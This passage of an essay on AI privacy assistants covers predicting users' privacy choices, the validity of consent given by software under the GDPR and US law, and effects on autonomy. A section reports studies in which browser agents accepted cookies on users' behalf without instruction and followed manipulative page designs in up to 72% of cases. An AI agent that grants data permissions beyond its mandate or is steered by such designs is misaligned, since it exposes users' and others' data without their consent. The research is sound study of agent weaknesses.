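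The test also left out the least settled cases, because Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers. When a task needed the data, participants gave one of these answers only about 45% of the time. More often, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85% therefore measures only how well software can predict firm preferences. Participants answered in a single session of about 18 minutes, so the study cannot show whether they would have made the same choices a week later.

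Accuracy tended to be highest where people agreed and little was at stake. The software was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but was right only 59% of the time about payment details and 64% about employment details. In the social category, which includes text messages and Instagram, it shared 23% of what participants would have refused to share, the highest rate of any category. This is worrying for someone like Jonas, because messages and social media often contain other people's information.

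Some users were also much easier to predict than others. The software was right every time for 13% of them, but its accuracy averaged only 70% for the fifth of users with the worst results. One person was generally willing to share data for travel and health but not for finance or shopping, and the software got only 49% of this person's decisions right. The software had apparently applied a pattern from one area to another where the pattern did not hold.

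The participants' own choices were also an imperfect standard. When they mistakenly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time, compared with 38% when they realised it was unnecessary. A requester that convincingly claims to need someone's data can therefore change both that person's answer and the history their assistant learns from.

### Newer models without past choices

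*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well more recent language models could predict a person's privacy choices without having seen any of them. The test covered 1,000 participants from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. Nine models received a description of each participant's attitudes to privacy, experience with AI and, where available, age and education. The models then predicted the participant's answers to questions such as how often they share their name or phone number with a chatbot.

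The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40.4% of the questions correctly. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so guessing would be right roughly 20 to 30% of the time. The model's accuracy is still far too low for an assistant that acts alone. As the privacy paradox would suggest, people's stated attitudes were often not the most useful information for predicting their answers. The models were least accurate for people who used AI a lot, who may also be the most likely to adopt an assistant.

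The more capable models released since then may not do much better with the same information, because larger models, more reasoning and instructions based on theories of privacy made almost no difference in the test. The models seem to have lacked information about the individual. Similarly, EXOSOUL's personality profiles explained little of what students did online.

*PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a richer source. It reconstructs a person's outlook from their past comments on Hacker News, an online forum about technology, and it predicted people's privacy concerns significantly better than the methods it was compared with. This shows that ordinary writing contains useful clues about those concerns. But they don't always match a person's decisions, since someone who expresses a worry in a discussion may still accept the next cookie banner they see.

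### How browser agents answer consent banners

An assistant that correctly predicts that its user would refuse still has to carry out the refusal. Browser agents, which use a language model to operate a web browser, already answer consent banners while doing other tasks.

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight popular agents from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. They asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a website they had built. One page had a cookie banner that made rejecting cookies as easy as accepting them. In different versions, the banner left the page readable, covered the product information, or kept the page empty until the agent responded.

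| Agent | Page readable | Information covered | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | rejects | closes banner | accepts |
| Claude for Chrome | ignores | rejects | rejects |
| ChatGPT Agent | bypasses | closes banner | accepts |
| Comet | blocks banner | blocks banner | blocks banner |
| Nova Act | ignores | accepts | accepts |
| Project Mariner | consults user | consults user | consults user |
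| Director | closes banner | bypasses | rejects |
| Browser Use with Chrome | ignores | bypasses | accepts |
| Browser Use with Chromium | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one version. The researchers had not told them what the user wanted, so accepting was not a failed prediction. Most of the agents seem to have treated the banner as an obstacle to finding the shoes. Claude Computer Use, for example, rejected cookies when it could easily have ignored the banner, but accepted them when it had to respond. People who accept cookies as a "necessary evil" behave similarly. Browser Use with Chromium accepted every time because its developers had included a browser extension to get rid of banners.

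None of the agents sent an opt-out signal such as Global Privacy Control. The products have probably changed since these tests in 2025, but the results show that an agent can make privacy choices even when nobody has decided how it should make them.

Real banners are often less fair than the one in this test. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built four imitation websites with 14 manipulative designs. One was a cookie pop-up with a prominent blue "accept" button and a "reject" option hidden behind several clicks. When a page contained a single manipulative design, the six agents they tested took the action it steered them toward 41% of the time on average.

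The rates for individual agents ranged from 12% to 72%. The two most susceptible agents were also among the best at completing their tasks, apparently because they dealt with pop-ups in whatever way let them continue. Some others avoided the manipulation only because they got stuck or gave up before reaching it. Warnings had a limited effect, since even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular design reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

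*DECEPTICON* (2025) found that manipulative designs worked on agents more than 70% of the time, compared with 31 to 33% for a group of 200 people. Larger models and models that reasoned more were more susceptible. These results undermine the hope that software would resist the tricks that wear people down. A safer design would settle the privacy choice before the agent starts its task, so that finishing the task could not become a reason to accept less privacy.

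Even if an assistant clicks the option the user would choose, the website may not follow it. According to *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), websites often set cookies before visitors answer the consent banner, or even after they refuse.

### When to grant, refuse or ask

Since its predictions will sometimes be wrong, an assistant needs a rule for acting on them. One approach is to estimate the cost of each possible mistake and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a wrong grant costs the user 10 points, a wrong refusal costs 2, and a question costs 0.5 for the interruption. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the chance that the user would agree, the expected costs are:

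- granting: 10 × (1 − p)
- refusing: 2 × p
- asking: 0.5

| Chance that the user would agree | Granting | Refusing | Asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.30 | 1.94 | 0.50 | grant |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.50 | ask |
| 20% | 8.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | refuse |

Under these assumptions, the assistant should grant a request only if the chance that the user would agree is above 95%, refuse it if the chance is below 25%, and otherwise ask the user. It needs to be only 75% sure that the user would disagree before it refuses, because a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong grant.

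The weight given to a wrong grant or refusal should depend on the request. Refusing a newsletter that the user wanted does almost no harm, while refusing a hospital's request for an allergy record could be dangerous. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether they could undo an agent's action, as well as whether it matched what they wanted. A wrong grant could count for less if the user can fully reverse it. Jonas would also want to count harm to his friends, which a rule based only on inconvenience to the user would leave out.

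Questions become more of a burden as people tire of them. If the burden of asking doubled to 1, the assistant would grant when the chance of agreement was above 90% and refuse when it was below 50%. If the burden rose above about 1.67, asking would never be worthwhile, and the assistant would grant whenever the chance of agreement was more than 83%.

The rule also needs a reliable estimate of that chance. If an assistant gives a group of requests a score of 97%, the user should agree to about 97% of them. Language models do not always provide such reliable scores. In Groschupp and colleagues' study, GPT-4o tended to give higher confidence scores when more participants shared its answer, but the newer GPT-4.1 almost always gave high scores, whether or not participants agreed with it. An assistant that relied on scores like GPT-4.1's would rarely ask the user, even when it should.

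### What overall accuracy hides

Wu and colleagues' data show how misleading it can be to count wrong grants and wrong refusals equally. Their software wrongly granted 15.2% of the 2,319 requests participants refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of the 5,244 they allowed. The table applies the illustrative costs to these results and three simpler policies.

| Policy | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals | Accuracy | Total cost |
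|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2,319 | 0 | 69% | 23,190 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 5,244 | 31% | 10,488 |
| Let the software decide everything | 352 | 776 | 85% | 5,072 |
| Ask about everything, with careful answers | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3,782 |

Accepting everything is more than twice as accurate as refusing everything, but it also does more than twice as much harm, so someone who compared the two policies only by accuracy would choose the more harmful one.

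Accepting every request, as a tired user might, is the worst-performing policy in the table. Compared with a user who does this, the software prevents about 85% of the wrong grants but makes 776 wrong refusals. This is good evidence that an assistant can serve people better than their own hurried clicks, even though it makes many mistakes.

A careful user would do better to answer every question than to let the software decide everything. Participants would have refused about 7% of the requests that the software would have granted. At 10 points per error, the average penalty is about 0.7 points per grant, which is more than the 0.5 points for asking. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that acted only on confident predictions. It decided 26% of the requests with 94.4% accuracy and left the rest to the user. Its total penalty would be between about 3,000 and 3,900 points, depending on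 how many of its errors were wrong grants.

However, people who face thousands of questions stop answering carefully. If inattention led users to accept 6% of the requests they would otherwise refuse, asking about everything would be worse than letting the software decide. An assistant should therefore ask only when its predictions are poor or when wrongly granting a request would be especially harmful, as with payment details or other people's data.

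## Whether consent given by an assistant is valid

Even if an assistant predicts its user's choices perfectly, its consent may not give a requester the same permission as the user's own. If a neighbour takes Lena's bicycle without asking, she has not lent it to him, even if he knew for certain that she would have agreed.

### What consent does

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong someone. Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg call consent with this effect "morally transformative" in *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018). Cameron quotes their examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2018): without consent, borrowing a car becomes theft, surgery becomes battery, and using personal information becomes an invasion of privacy.

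Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have to obtain it. *Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes consent as agreement to a particular act under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a blood test for anaemia has not agreed to let the laboratory sell the sample. The patient must also be capable of making the decision, have the relevant information, and agree voluntarily. Some philosophers require the patient to understand the information, while others think a clear explanation and a fair chance to take it in are enough.

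The standard for valid consent is higher when more is at stake. A nurse drawing blood does not have to explain the tiny risks of a needle prick at length, but a surgeon has to explain much more before an operation. Similarly, an assistant's consent might be valid for letting a shop remember the user's clothing size but not for giving a company the user's genetic data.

There is also disagreement about what consent is. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between consent as a state of mind, as an act of communication, and as a combination of the two. If consent is a state of mind, an assistant has little to report when Lena has never heard of the firm that wants her data. If it is an act of communication, the assistant's click could count, provided Lena had authorised it to answer for her. The paper adopts the combined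 view, which an assistant can satisfy only if Lena's earlier decision to delegate counts as the required state of mind for requests she never sees.

### The case for delegation

People often authorise others to agree on their behalf. A lawyer can sign a contract for a client, and a relative with medical power of attorney can approve an operation. In an advance directive, people decide about treatment they may need when they can no longer speak for themselves. These agreements are valid because the person chose to hand over the decision or made it in advance. If Lena understands what her assistant does, knows how often it makes mistakes and can switch it off, her choice to use it is informed and voluntary. The agreements it later makes for her might then be valid because of that choice.

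Medical ethics gives this argument some support. Many patients would rather leave certain decisions to their doctor, and one defence of letting them is that informed consent is a right, not a duty. *Informed Consent* describes an instruction such as "decide in my name unless I ask to resume control" as relatively easy to accept. Since 2018, US federal regulations have also let people who give blood for one medical study authorise its use in future studies without consenting to each. Consent also does not lapse when a person stops thinking about it. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a parent who lends a child the car and goes to sleep; the child still has permission to drive.

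Bioethicists usually reject blanket permission for a doctor to do whatever seems appropriate. People may be unable to give up some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. Advance directives and medical proxies mostly apply when the patient cannot answer, whereas an assistant can nearly always ask its user. Lawyers are a better comparison, since their clients can answer for themselves. But lawyers understand what they sign and owe their clients professional duties, and American professional rules leave some decisions to the client, such as whether to settle a lawsuit.

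The comparison also depends on what the user has delegated. If the assistant only delivers Lena's own answers, a wrong grant misreports her answer, and the requester has no real permission. If Lena has authorised it to use its own judgement, a wrong grant can be valid consent that she regrets, much as a company has to pay when its purchasing manager orders the wrong paper.

If 7% of an assistant's grants were wrong, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, 70 of every 1,000 permissions from a messenger would be void, and neither Lena nor the requesters would know which. All 1,000 permissions from a representative could be valid, but only if Lena had knowingly accepted that many mistakes. In most designs, a privacy assistant is meant to follow the user's preferences, which is a messenger's job. The argument from lawyers and proxies supports only representatives, so anyone who used it to justify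 an assistant would have to tell users that they were handing over the decision itself.

### Specific purposes, unforeseen uses and withdrawal

Suppose Lena tells her assistant that sports apps may have her location. Apeiron and colleagues model a consent as a link between the person who gives it, the party that receives it, an action, the receiver's stated goal and the rules the two have agreed on, and a change to the action, goal or rules requires a new consent. Lena's instruction specifies who is giving permission and what kind of data it covers, but the assistant has to fill in most of the consent, including which app will receive her location, what the app will do with it and what rules will apply.

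Lena could instead let sports apps use her location during a run if they use it only to draw her route and delete it within a month. The assistant would then only check whether a request matched her instruction, and its answer would be much closer to a decision she had made in advance. But she would need many such instructions, and the data protection blogger ava, in *the flaws of digital consent management* (2026), doubts that ordinary users would write separate rules for a banner that lists 4 partners and one that lists 1,500.

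Consent cannot cover every detail, even when people give it in person, so specificity is a matter of degree. A reasonable test is whether Lena, on learning of a particular use, would recognise it as something she had agreed to. The detailed instruction would usually pass this test, while "sports apps may have my location" would often fail.

Even detailed instructions to an assistant cannot cover a use of data that nobody has thought of yet. In *Big Data*, Froomkin (2018) argues that true informed consent is impossible when firms analyse large collections of data to find unexpected patterns, because the firm does not yet know what it is asking people to agree to. An assistant could refuse open-ended requests, or agree only to purposes the firm names, for a limited time.

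Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi compare consent to the use of personal data with consent in medical research and identify three problems: a lack of transparency, the reuse of data for new purposes, and a lack of meaningful alternatives. An assistant could help most with transparency, since it can read the terms and compare them with other firms'. It can do little about the lack of alternatives. If a school communicates with parents only through an app that requires them to share their data, an assistant's consent is no more voluntary than a parent's.

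People must also be able to withdraw consent. Delegation could make this harder, because users can't withdraw permissions they don't know exist. An assistant would therefore have to keep a list of everything it had allowed. Even then, no assistant can guarantee that withdrawing consent will undo its effects, since a firm that stops using Lena's location may already have worked out where she lives and sold that information.

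Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg consider software that explains requests for the firm and software that chooses and answers for the user. They think both could improve on today's take-it-or-leave-it notices, but they want consent to be a continuing partnership in which the two sides keep adjusting what they have agreed. *Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) describes a prototype that suggests how this could work. A viewer has let a television service use their viewing history to recommend programmes. The service has to ask again before using their interest in adult films to recommend events, because doing so could reveal their sexual preferences.

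Continual consent deals with new uses better than a single decision to delegate, but it interrupts people more often. An assistant could limit the interruptions by watching for changes and raising only those that matter. Partnership is also difficult when the parties have no existing relationship. Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg themselves give the example of the "Internet of other people's things", such as a smart speaker in a friend's kitchen, whose maker may have had no dealings with the guests.

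Andreotta and Lundgren are more open to delegation. They think automated consent is feasible, but want several ethical questions addressed before it becomes common: whether it would prevent users from giving informed consent, whether people would lose online skills, what the assistant would have to collect about them, how automated consent would affect business models, and who would be responsible for the assistant's decisions. In their view, these questions arise for every version of automated consent, including software that rejects everything. This is plausible for skills and business models, but informed consent is a much less pressing question for software that only refuses, because it never gives consent.

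### Comparison with ordinary clicking

A common reply is that people who click for themselves don't give informed consent either. ava reports a reader's remark that human consent based on real understanding is a "polite fiction", and largely agrees. The study by Bakos and colleagues supports this, since hardly any of its software shoppers opened the licence.

Firms that accept consent from people who click "agree" without reading the terms can't consistently reject an assistant's consent only because its user hasn't read them. If consent is meant to protect people from harm or deception, an assistant that reads every request and spots misleading wording may protect users better than they would protect themselves when tired.

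Consent may be defective whether a user gives it directly or through an assistant. Solove's view that most privacy consent is murky would apply to both. If a firm's permission is doubtful because a user did not understand the request, it is no stronger when her software clicks "accept" without her knowledge.

An ordinary click may be better than consent given by an assistant in one respect. ava argues that data protection law is mainly concerned with whether people had a direct choice and a chance to inform themselves, even if they ignored it. This resembles the philosophical view that a fair chance to understand is enough for valid consent. People who skip a notice have had that chance, which they lose if an assistant answers before the notice appears.

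A defender of delegation could reply that the user had a chance to decide when setting up the assistant. The user would keep much of that chance if the assistant saved each request, explained it in plain language and allowed the user to reverse its answer before the requesting firm received any data. That seems adequate for minor requests. For a large or permanent disclosure, such as genetic data, asking the user directly would be safer.

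### Refusing and agreeing

These problems mostly disappear when an assistant only refuses. A firm that needs consent has no permission by default, so a refusal changes nothing. Medical ethics treats refusals similarly. *Informed Consent* notes that a patient's "no" often stands even when the patient lacks the information or capacity to give a valid "yes". If a man refuses a beneficial operation because of a simple misunderstanding, doctors still may not strap him to a bed and perform it.

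| What the assistant does | What changes | Does this require valid consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses advertising cookies | nothing: the site still has no permission | no |
| Leaves the banner unanswered | nothing, if the law does not treat silence as consent | no |
| Withdraws an earlier consent | the firm's permission ends | no, but the user must have authorised the withdrawal |
| Objects to direct marketing | the firm has to stop | no, but the user must have authorised the objection |
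| Accepts advertising cookies | the site gains a permission | yes |

An assistant needs some authority to withdraw consent or object, because doing so changes what the firm may do. It needs less authority than it would to agree, because withdrawing or objecting returns control to the user. A wrong refusal can leave the user worse off, which makes it unwise but does not invalidate it.

The difference between refusing and agreeing is greater when the data is about other people. Jonas's assistant can, without asking anyone, refuse to share his contact list. If it agreed, it could at most give Jonas's permission, because people can consent only to uses of what is theirs to control. His friends would not have consented, however carefully he had set up the software.

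Pasquale and Carter expect consumers' agents to be useful mainly for turning down objectionable terms, not for negotiating them. An assistant limited in this way could refuse requests on its own and bring the rest to the user with a recommendation. This saves less time than full delegation, but it avoids the need to defend consent that no person gave.

### Consent under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which the person gives by a statement or clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A firm that relies on consent must be able to prove it, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. For sensitive data such as health records, consent must also be explicit, meaning the person must state it expressly.

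*Recommendations and Automation in the Consenting Process* (Kortesniemi and Kremer, 2018) checks four designs against these rules. In the first and simplest, users find the information and choose every setting themselves. In the second, an independent adviser recommends settings. The third turns the recommendations into a slider. Users choose how much data processing to accept and press a consent button, and they can view the details if they want. In the fourth, an assistant learns from past behaviour and adjusts all consents without involving the user.

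Kortesniemi and Kremer think the first three designs could comply with the GDPR. The slider resembles a set of pre-ticked boxes, which don't count as consent, but the GDPR allows people to consent by choosing technical settings. They would accept the slider if the summary were accurate and the adviser impartial. They call the fourth design "a step too far", because a general choice made earlier is unlikely to be an informed decision about a specific later use. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on people.

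The GDPR restricts automated decisions, such as software rejecting a loan application, but permits some if the person explicitly consents. A user might therefore explicitly authorise the profile from which the assistant decides. This could make the profiling lawful, but each requester would still need specific and informed consent to its own use of the data.

Morel and Fischer-Hübner reach much the same conclusion five years later. They find that fully automated consent is almost always unlawful, but that software could lawfully refuse or withdraw consent. The GDPR expressly allows people to object, by automated means, to some uses of their data. High accuracy would not make automated consent valid, because a correct guess about someone's wishes is still not an action by that person.

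Two examples show how strict this reading is. Some researchers have proposed an assistant that agrees to a request but holds the data back for a while so that the user can object. Morel and Fischer-Hübner reply that this would not be valid consent, because it treats the user's silence as agreement. Firefox has offered one setting that rejects cookies wherever possible and another that accepts them when it finds no way to reject them. Morel and Fischer-Hübner object only to the acceptances.

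The legal difficulty arises when software chooses whether to consent on a user's behalf, but software can pass on consent that the user has already given. For example, if a user chooses to let a particular newspaper measure its audience, her browser can pass on that choice. Germany's recognised consent services do the same with the decisions they store.

Invalid consent is mainly a problem for the requester, which would be using data without a legal basis. In *can agentic AI consent on your behalf?* (2026), ava points out that a website may not know whether the user or an agent clicked, or what the user had told the agent to do. She expects firms to argue that unhappy users should have configured their agents better. That argument may affect who bears the consequences of a mistake, but it does not give firms the proof of consent that the GDPR requires. An assistant could help by sending a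 record of the user's instruction, though the record would also show if the instruction was too vague.

Regulators have concentrated on other risks of AI agents. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* that several technology companies had agreed not to train AI models on private messages. The Commission was also concerned that people who write to someone who uses an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. It did not discuss whether an agent can consent for its user.

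*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a guide by the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, for organisations that use agents to process data. Those organisations remain responsible for obeying the law, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), considers agents a fundamental challenge to laws that rely on consent and fixed purposes. Until a court or regulator decides whether consent given by an agent is valid, a firm that relies on it is taking a considerable legal risk.

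### California's authorised agents

California's privacy act lets people authorise someone else to opt them out of the sale of their data. The regulations define an authorised agent as a natural person or business entity, so software would not qualify by itself, although the company that runs it could. A firm can reject the opt-out if the agent does not provide the consumer's signed permission. When an agent asks to see, correct or delete data, the firm can also require the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly. Opt-out signals such as Global Privacy Control are simpler because the browser sends them without a signed form.

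Consent is harder to delegate than refusal. The act defines consent much as the GDPR does, and adds that it must be for a "narrowly defined particular purpose". Accepting broad terms of use is not enough. The definition lets a legal guardian, a person with power of attorney, or a conservator (someone a court appoints to manage another person's affairs) consent for a consumer, but it does not include ordinary authorised agents. Lena's signed permission could therefore let a company that runs an assistant refuse the sale of her data, but would not ordinarily let it consent for her.

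### Contracts that software makes

American contract law is much more permissive toward software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that can act without a person reviewing what they do. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. The official comments raise the possibility that advances in artificial intelligence might allow these programs to act autonomously. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

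These laws allow an assistant to bind its user, but they do not make every term enforceable. Under UETA, other law determines the contract's terms, and E-SIGN does not remove legal requirements unrelated to paper and signatures. Illinois, for instance, requires a written release from a person or their legally authorised representative before a firm collects their biometric data, such as a face scan. A contract between two programs would not by itself satisfy that rule.

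ava's example of an agent that buys the cheapest rosemary body lotion shows why a contract is different from consent to data use. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to order the lotion from a European shop.

| Part of the order | What the shop needs |
|---|---|
| Buying the lotion | a valid contract |
| Using Marta's address to deliver it | no separate consent, because delivery requires the address |
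| Sharing her data with 1,337 partners for advertising | her specific, informed consent |

Marta's instruction to buy the lotion may be enough for the first two, but it does not mention the partners. If the assistant accepts their cookies to reach the checkout, as some browser agents did in tests by Ukani and colleagues, the shop may have a valid sale but lack valid consent to the tracking.

The line is less clear in the United States, because many uses of data do not require consent and firms often rely on their terms of service. Pasquale and Carter support the legal scholars Kar and Yu, who regard most privacy policies as "pseudo-contract" that courts should not enforce. Kar and Yu would have courts ask whether a firm communicated a term cooperatively enough for both sides to share an understanding of it. A term that nobody could be expected to read would usually fail that test.

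Assistants could complicate this defence. If Marta's software had read every clause, a firm might argue that the terms had reached her and that she was bound by what her assistant accepted. An assistant that flagged and declined the objectionable clauses would not give the firm that argument, and it could still buy the lotion if the shop allowed the sale without those clauses.

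## Whether delegation respects the user's autonomy

Even if the law accepted consent given by an assistant, people who let an assistant make their privacy choices might lose some control over their own lives. Philosophers call this control autonomy and disagree about what it requires.

### Three accounts of autonomy

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin hold that people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Suppose Lena's running app asks to share her routes with advertisers before it shows her time. She wants to tap "accept" to see her time, but she also wishes she would stop giving her routes away for such small rewards. If she taps "accept", she acts on a desire she does not endorse.

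Others identify autonomy with deciding for oneself. On this view, Lena may take advice, but she must consider the request and answer it herself, even if she answers badly.

A third account starts from how much people rely on others for the knowledge they need to make a choice. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, call this help "scaffolding". Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, give the example of buying a house. A sensible buyer looks at property websites, asks relatives who own homes and hires a lawyer, and the purchase is still the buyer's own decision. Allen and colleagues think language models could similarly help patients before an operation, and they regard such help as part of autonomy.

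The three accounts can judge the same software differently.

| What Lena's assistant does | Acting on endorsed desires | Deciding for oneself | Deciding with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request before she sees it, following a wish she has thought about | respects her autonomy | does not, because she never considered this request | depends on whether she can see, understand and change what it did |
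| Explains the request and lets her answer | may not help, because she can still tap "accept" against her better judgement | respects her autonomy | respects her autonomy if the explanation helps her apply her values |
| Copies her past taps without telling her | fails her whenever those taps went against her considered wishes | does not | does not |

Delegation is more compatible with the second account than the table suggests, because choosing an assistant is also a decision. Someone who hires an accountant still runs their own finances. But the less a request resembles what Lena had in mind when she set up the assistant, the less her decision covers it.

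The third account gives only limited support to full delegation. In the system that Allen and colleagues propose, the software explains the operation and asks about the patient's values, a doctor reviews the conversation, and the patient decides. An assistant that answers requests on its own does much more than this software.

### The case for delegation

People often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but often puts it in the wrong bin, not knowing what it is made of or whether a particular bin leads to a recycling plant. Similarly, Lena wants to keep her routes private but has 36 apps to configure. If autonomy means acting on considered wishes, software that carries out those wishes makes her more autonomous.

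Delegation may also protect users from manipulation. John Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) tests AI assistants against three conditions for autonomy taken from Joseph Raz: people must understand the reasons for their choice, have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Many cookie banners fail the last condition. If an assistant settles the answer before the banner appears, the banner's design can't influence the choice. But software that chooses on the spot can be swayed by the same manipulative designs, as Ersoy and colleagues found when they tested browser agents.

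Danaher thinks assistants could help meet the second condition. Too many options can leave people unable to decide or regretting their choice, though he notes that the evidence is mixed. An assistant that removes the options a user would never want leaves a manageable range.

The last argument is that delegation frees attention for other things. In 1911 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead compared thinking to cavalry charges, which a general must save for decisive moments. He believed that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. Danaher adds that people who are short of money or time may benefit most from delegation, because research suggests that scarcity absorbs attention and leaves less for everything else.

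Delegating cookie banner choices saves users little effort. The argument for delegation is stronger for choices that people would like to make but never get round to, such as detailed app permissions, because an assistant gives users a say they currently lack.

### Loss of control

According to Danaher, assistants might reduce a person's control by breaking the link between what the person chooses and what happens, or by shaping the options the person chooses from.

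Danaher illustrates the first with a man who tells his partner that he has done the vacuuming, when he actually bought a robot that does it. The man can take credit for buying the robot but not for cleaning the floor. Danaher sees little harm in this when the task is a chore, and few people take pride in choosing cookie settings. Jonas might feel differently about his friends' phone numbers. If he thinks he owes it to his friends to look after their data, he may feel that leaving the job to software and forgetting about it is a poor way to do so.

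The writer Evgeny Morozov calls the second danger "invisible barbed wire". Software limits what people do, but they believe they are free to do anything because they never run into the limits. For example, a user whose assistant refused every request from medical researchers might never learn that the researchers had asked.

Danaher replies that users still decide whether to rely on the software and can understand their own reasons for doing so, even if they cannot follow its calculations. He thinks the serious problem arises only when relying on it becomes automatic. But he points out that people already do a great deal without thinking, such as driving familiar routes, returning greetings and saying "I love you." Anyone who objects to the software because it bypasses conscious choice has to explain why these habits are acceptable.

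Lena can catch herself tapping "accept" out of habit, but she cannot notice a decision that her assistant makes out of sight. For consent banners, this is a better distinction than saying that habits belong to the person while a company controls the software, because the people who designed the banners are partly responsible for the habit. The difference is a reason for the assistant to show Lena what it has done, but it does not rule out delegation.

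### Loss of skill

The writer Nicholas Carr argues that people who leave mental work to machines become worse at it. He relies partly on a 2006 experiment in which people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some used software that showed them which moves were allowed, and others had no help. The group with help was faster at first, but the group without it later solved the puzzle more efficiently and with fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, the group without help also remembered the solution better.

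Danaher accepts that skills probably fade when people stop using them, but asks whether the skill was worth keeping. His bank's software now sorts his spending into categories, so he no longer keeps track of it in his head, and he saves more money. He advises people to keep practising a task if doing it is valuable in itself or if there is a high risk of having to manage without the software.

Allen and colleagues make a similar reply to the fear of "autonomy atrophy", the idea that patients and doctors who rely on AI will lose the ability to manage consent without it. They note that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, said writing would ruin people's memories, and that its benefits far outweighed the harm. Danaher discusses the same passage but is more cautious. He says the benefits of writing are obvious in hindsight, which we don't yet have for AI assistants.

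Most people hardly ever read privacy policies, so they have little skill at it to lose by relying on an assistant. They do have some ability to notice odd requests, such as a torch app that asks for access to their contacts. This ability is worth keeping because they also need it when someone phones or comes to the door, where the assistant cannot help. The puzzle experiment suggests that an assistant might preserve it by occasionally asking Lena what she would answer before showing its recommendation. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for privacy choices, which are very different from the river-crossing puzzle in the experiment.

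### A profile that freezes or shapes the user

Lena has never considered whether medical researchers should have her heart-rate data. If she has to answer a request for it, she may discover that she cares about research more than she had realised. People sometimes form their preferences by choosing, which Allen and colleagues call "formative autonomy", a term they borrow from the philosopher Sarah Raskoff. If an assistant predicts Lena's answer and responds for her, she loses that chance to form a view.

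*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, warns that an assistant that infers what its user wants and supplies it could reinforce the user's present views. People who always agreed with us would similarly give us little reason to question our assumptions. An assistant designed to serve the user's long-term interests could challenge the user, but it might also become paternalistic and act on someone else's idea of what is good for them. The report leaves open which design is better and suggests that the answer may differ between, say, children and adults.

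A profile can also influence its user's preferences. When software asks Lena whether she values convenience more than privacy, the wording and order of the questions may suggest an answer. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudging" for systems that keep adjusting the options they present based on how each person responds.

Danaher responds that nobody forms their preferences entirely on their own. Religion, family and the state have always shaped them, often more forcefully than an app does, and someone has to decide the order in which options appear. This shows that influence is unavoidable, but not that every kind is equally acceptable. Allen and colleagues add that influence from software is easier to inspect, because auditors can examine how a program words its questions for thousands of people but could hardly do the same for every doctor.

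It is harder to tell whether the influence is helpful. Good advice should change some choices, so comparing the choices of people with and without an assistant is not enough. Allen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can explain a choice in terms of their own values, whether they still agree with it later, and how much they remember of the facts behind it. Testers could apply the same checks to a privacy assistant. People's answers vary from day to day even without an assistant, so testers would also need to know by how much.

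### When refusing the assistant becomes unrealistic

Danaher tells readers not to feel helpless, because nobody is forced to use an AI assistant. This may not remain true in practice. In a focus group for *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025), one expert warned that if privacy assistants became ubiquitous, people might depend on them so heavily that they could no longer realistically choose to go without them.

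If most visitors' software reads the terms, websites have less reason to keep them short or to limit the number of consent requests. People without an assistant could then have even more to read than they do today, and their formal freedom to refuse one would be of little practical use.

Gabriel and colleagues use the term "material dependence" for cases where giving up an assistant would harm the user. They imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a place on a support programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the developer then withdraws the product, the person has neither the assistant nor the programme. They argue that developers who let people become dependent on them take on duties of care similar to those of doctors and therapists. Losing a privacy assistant would usually do less damage, but someone hiding from a violent former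 partner might rely on it for safety.

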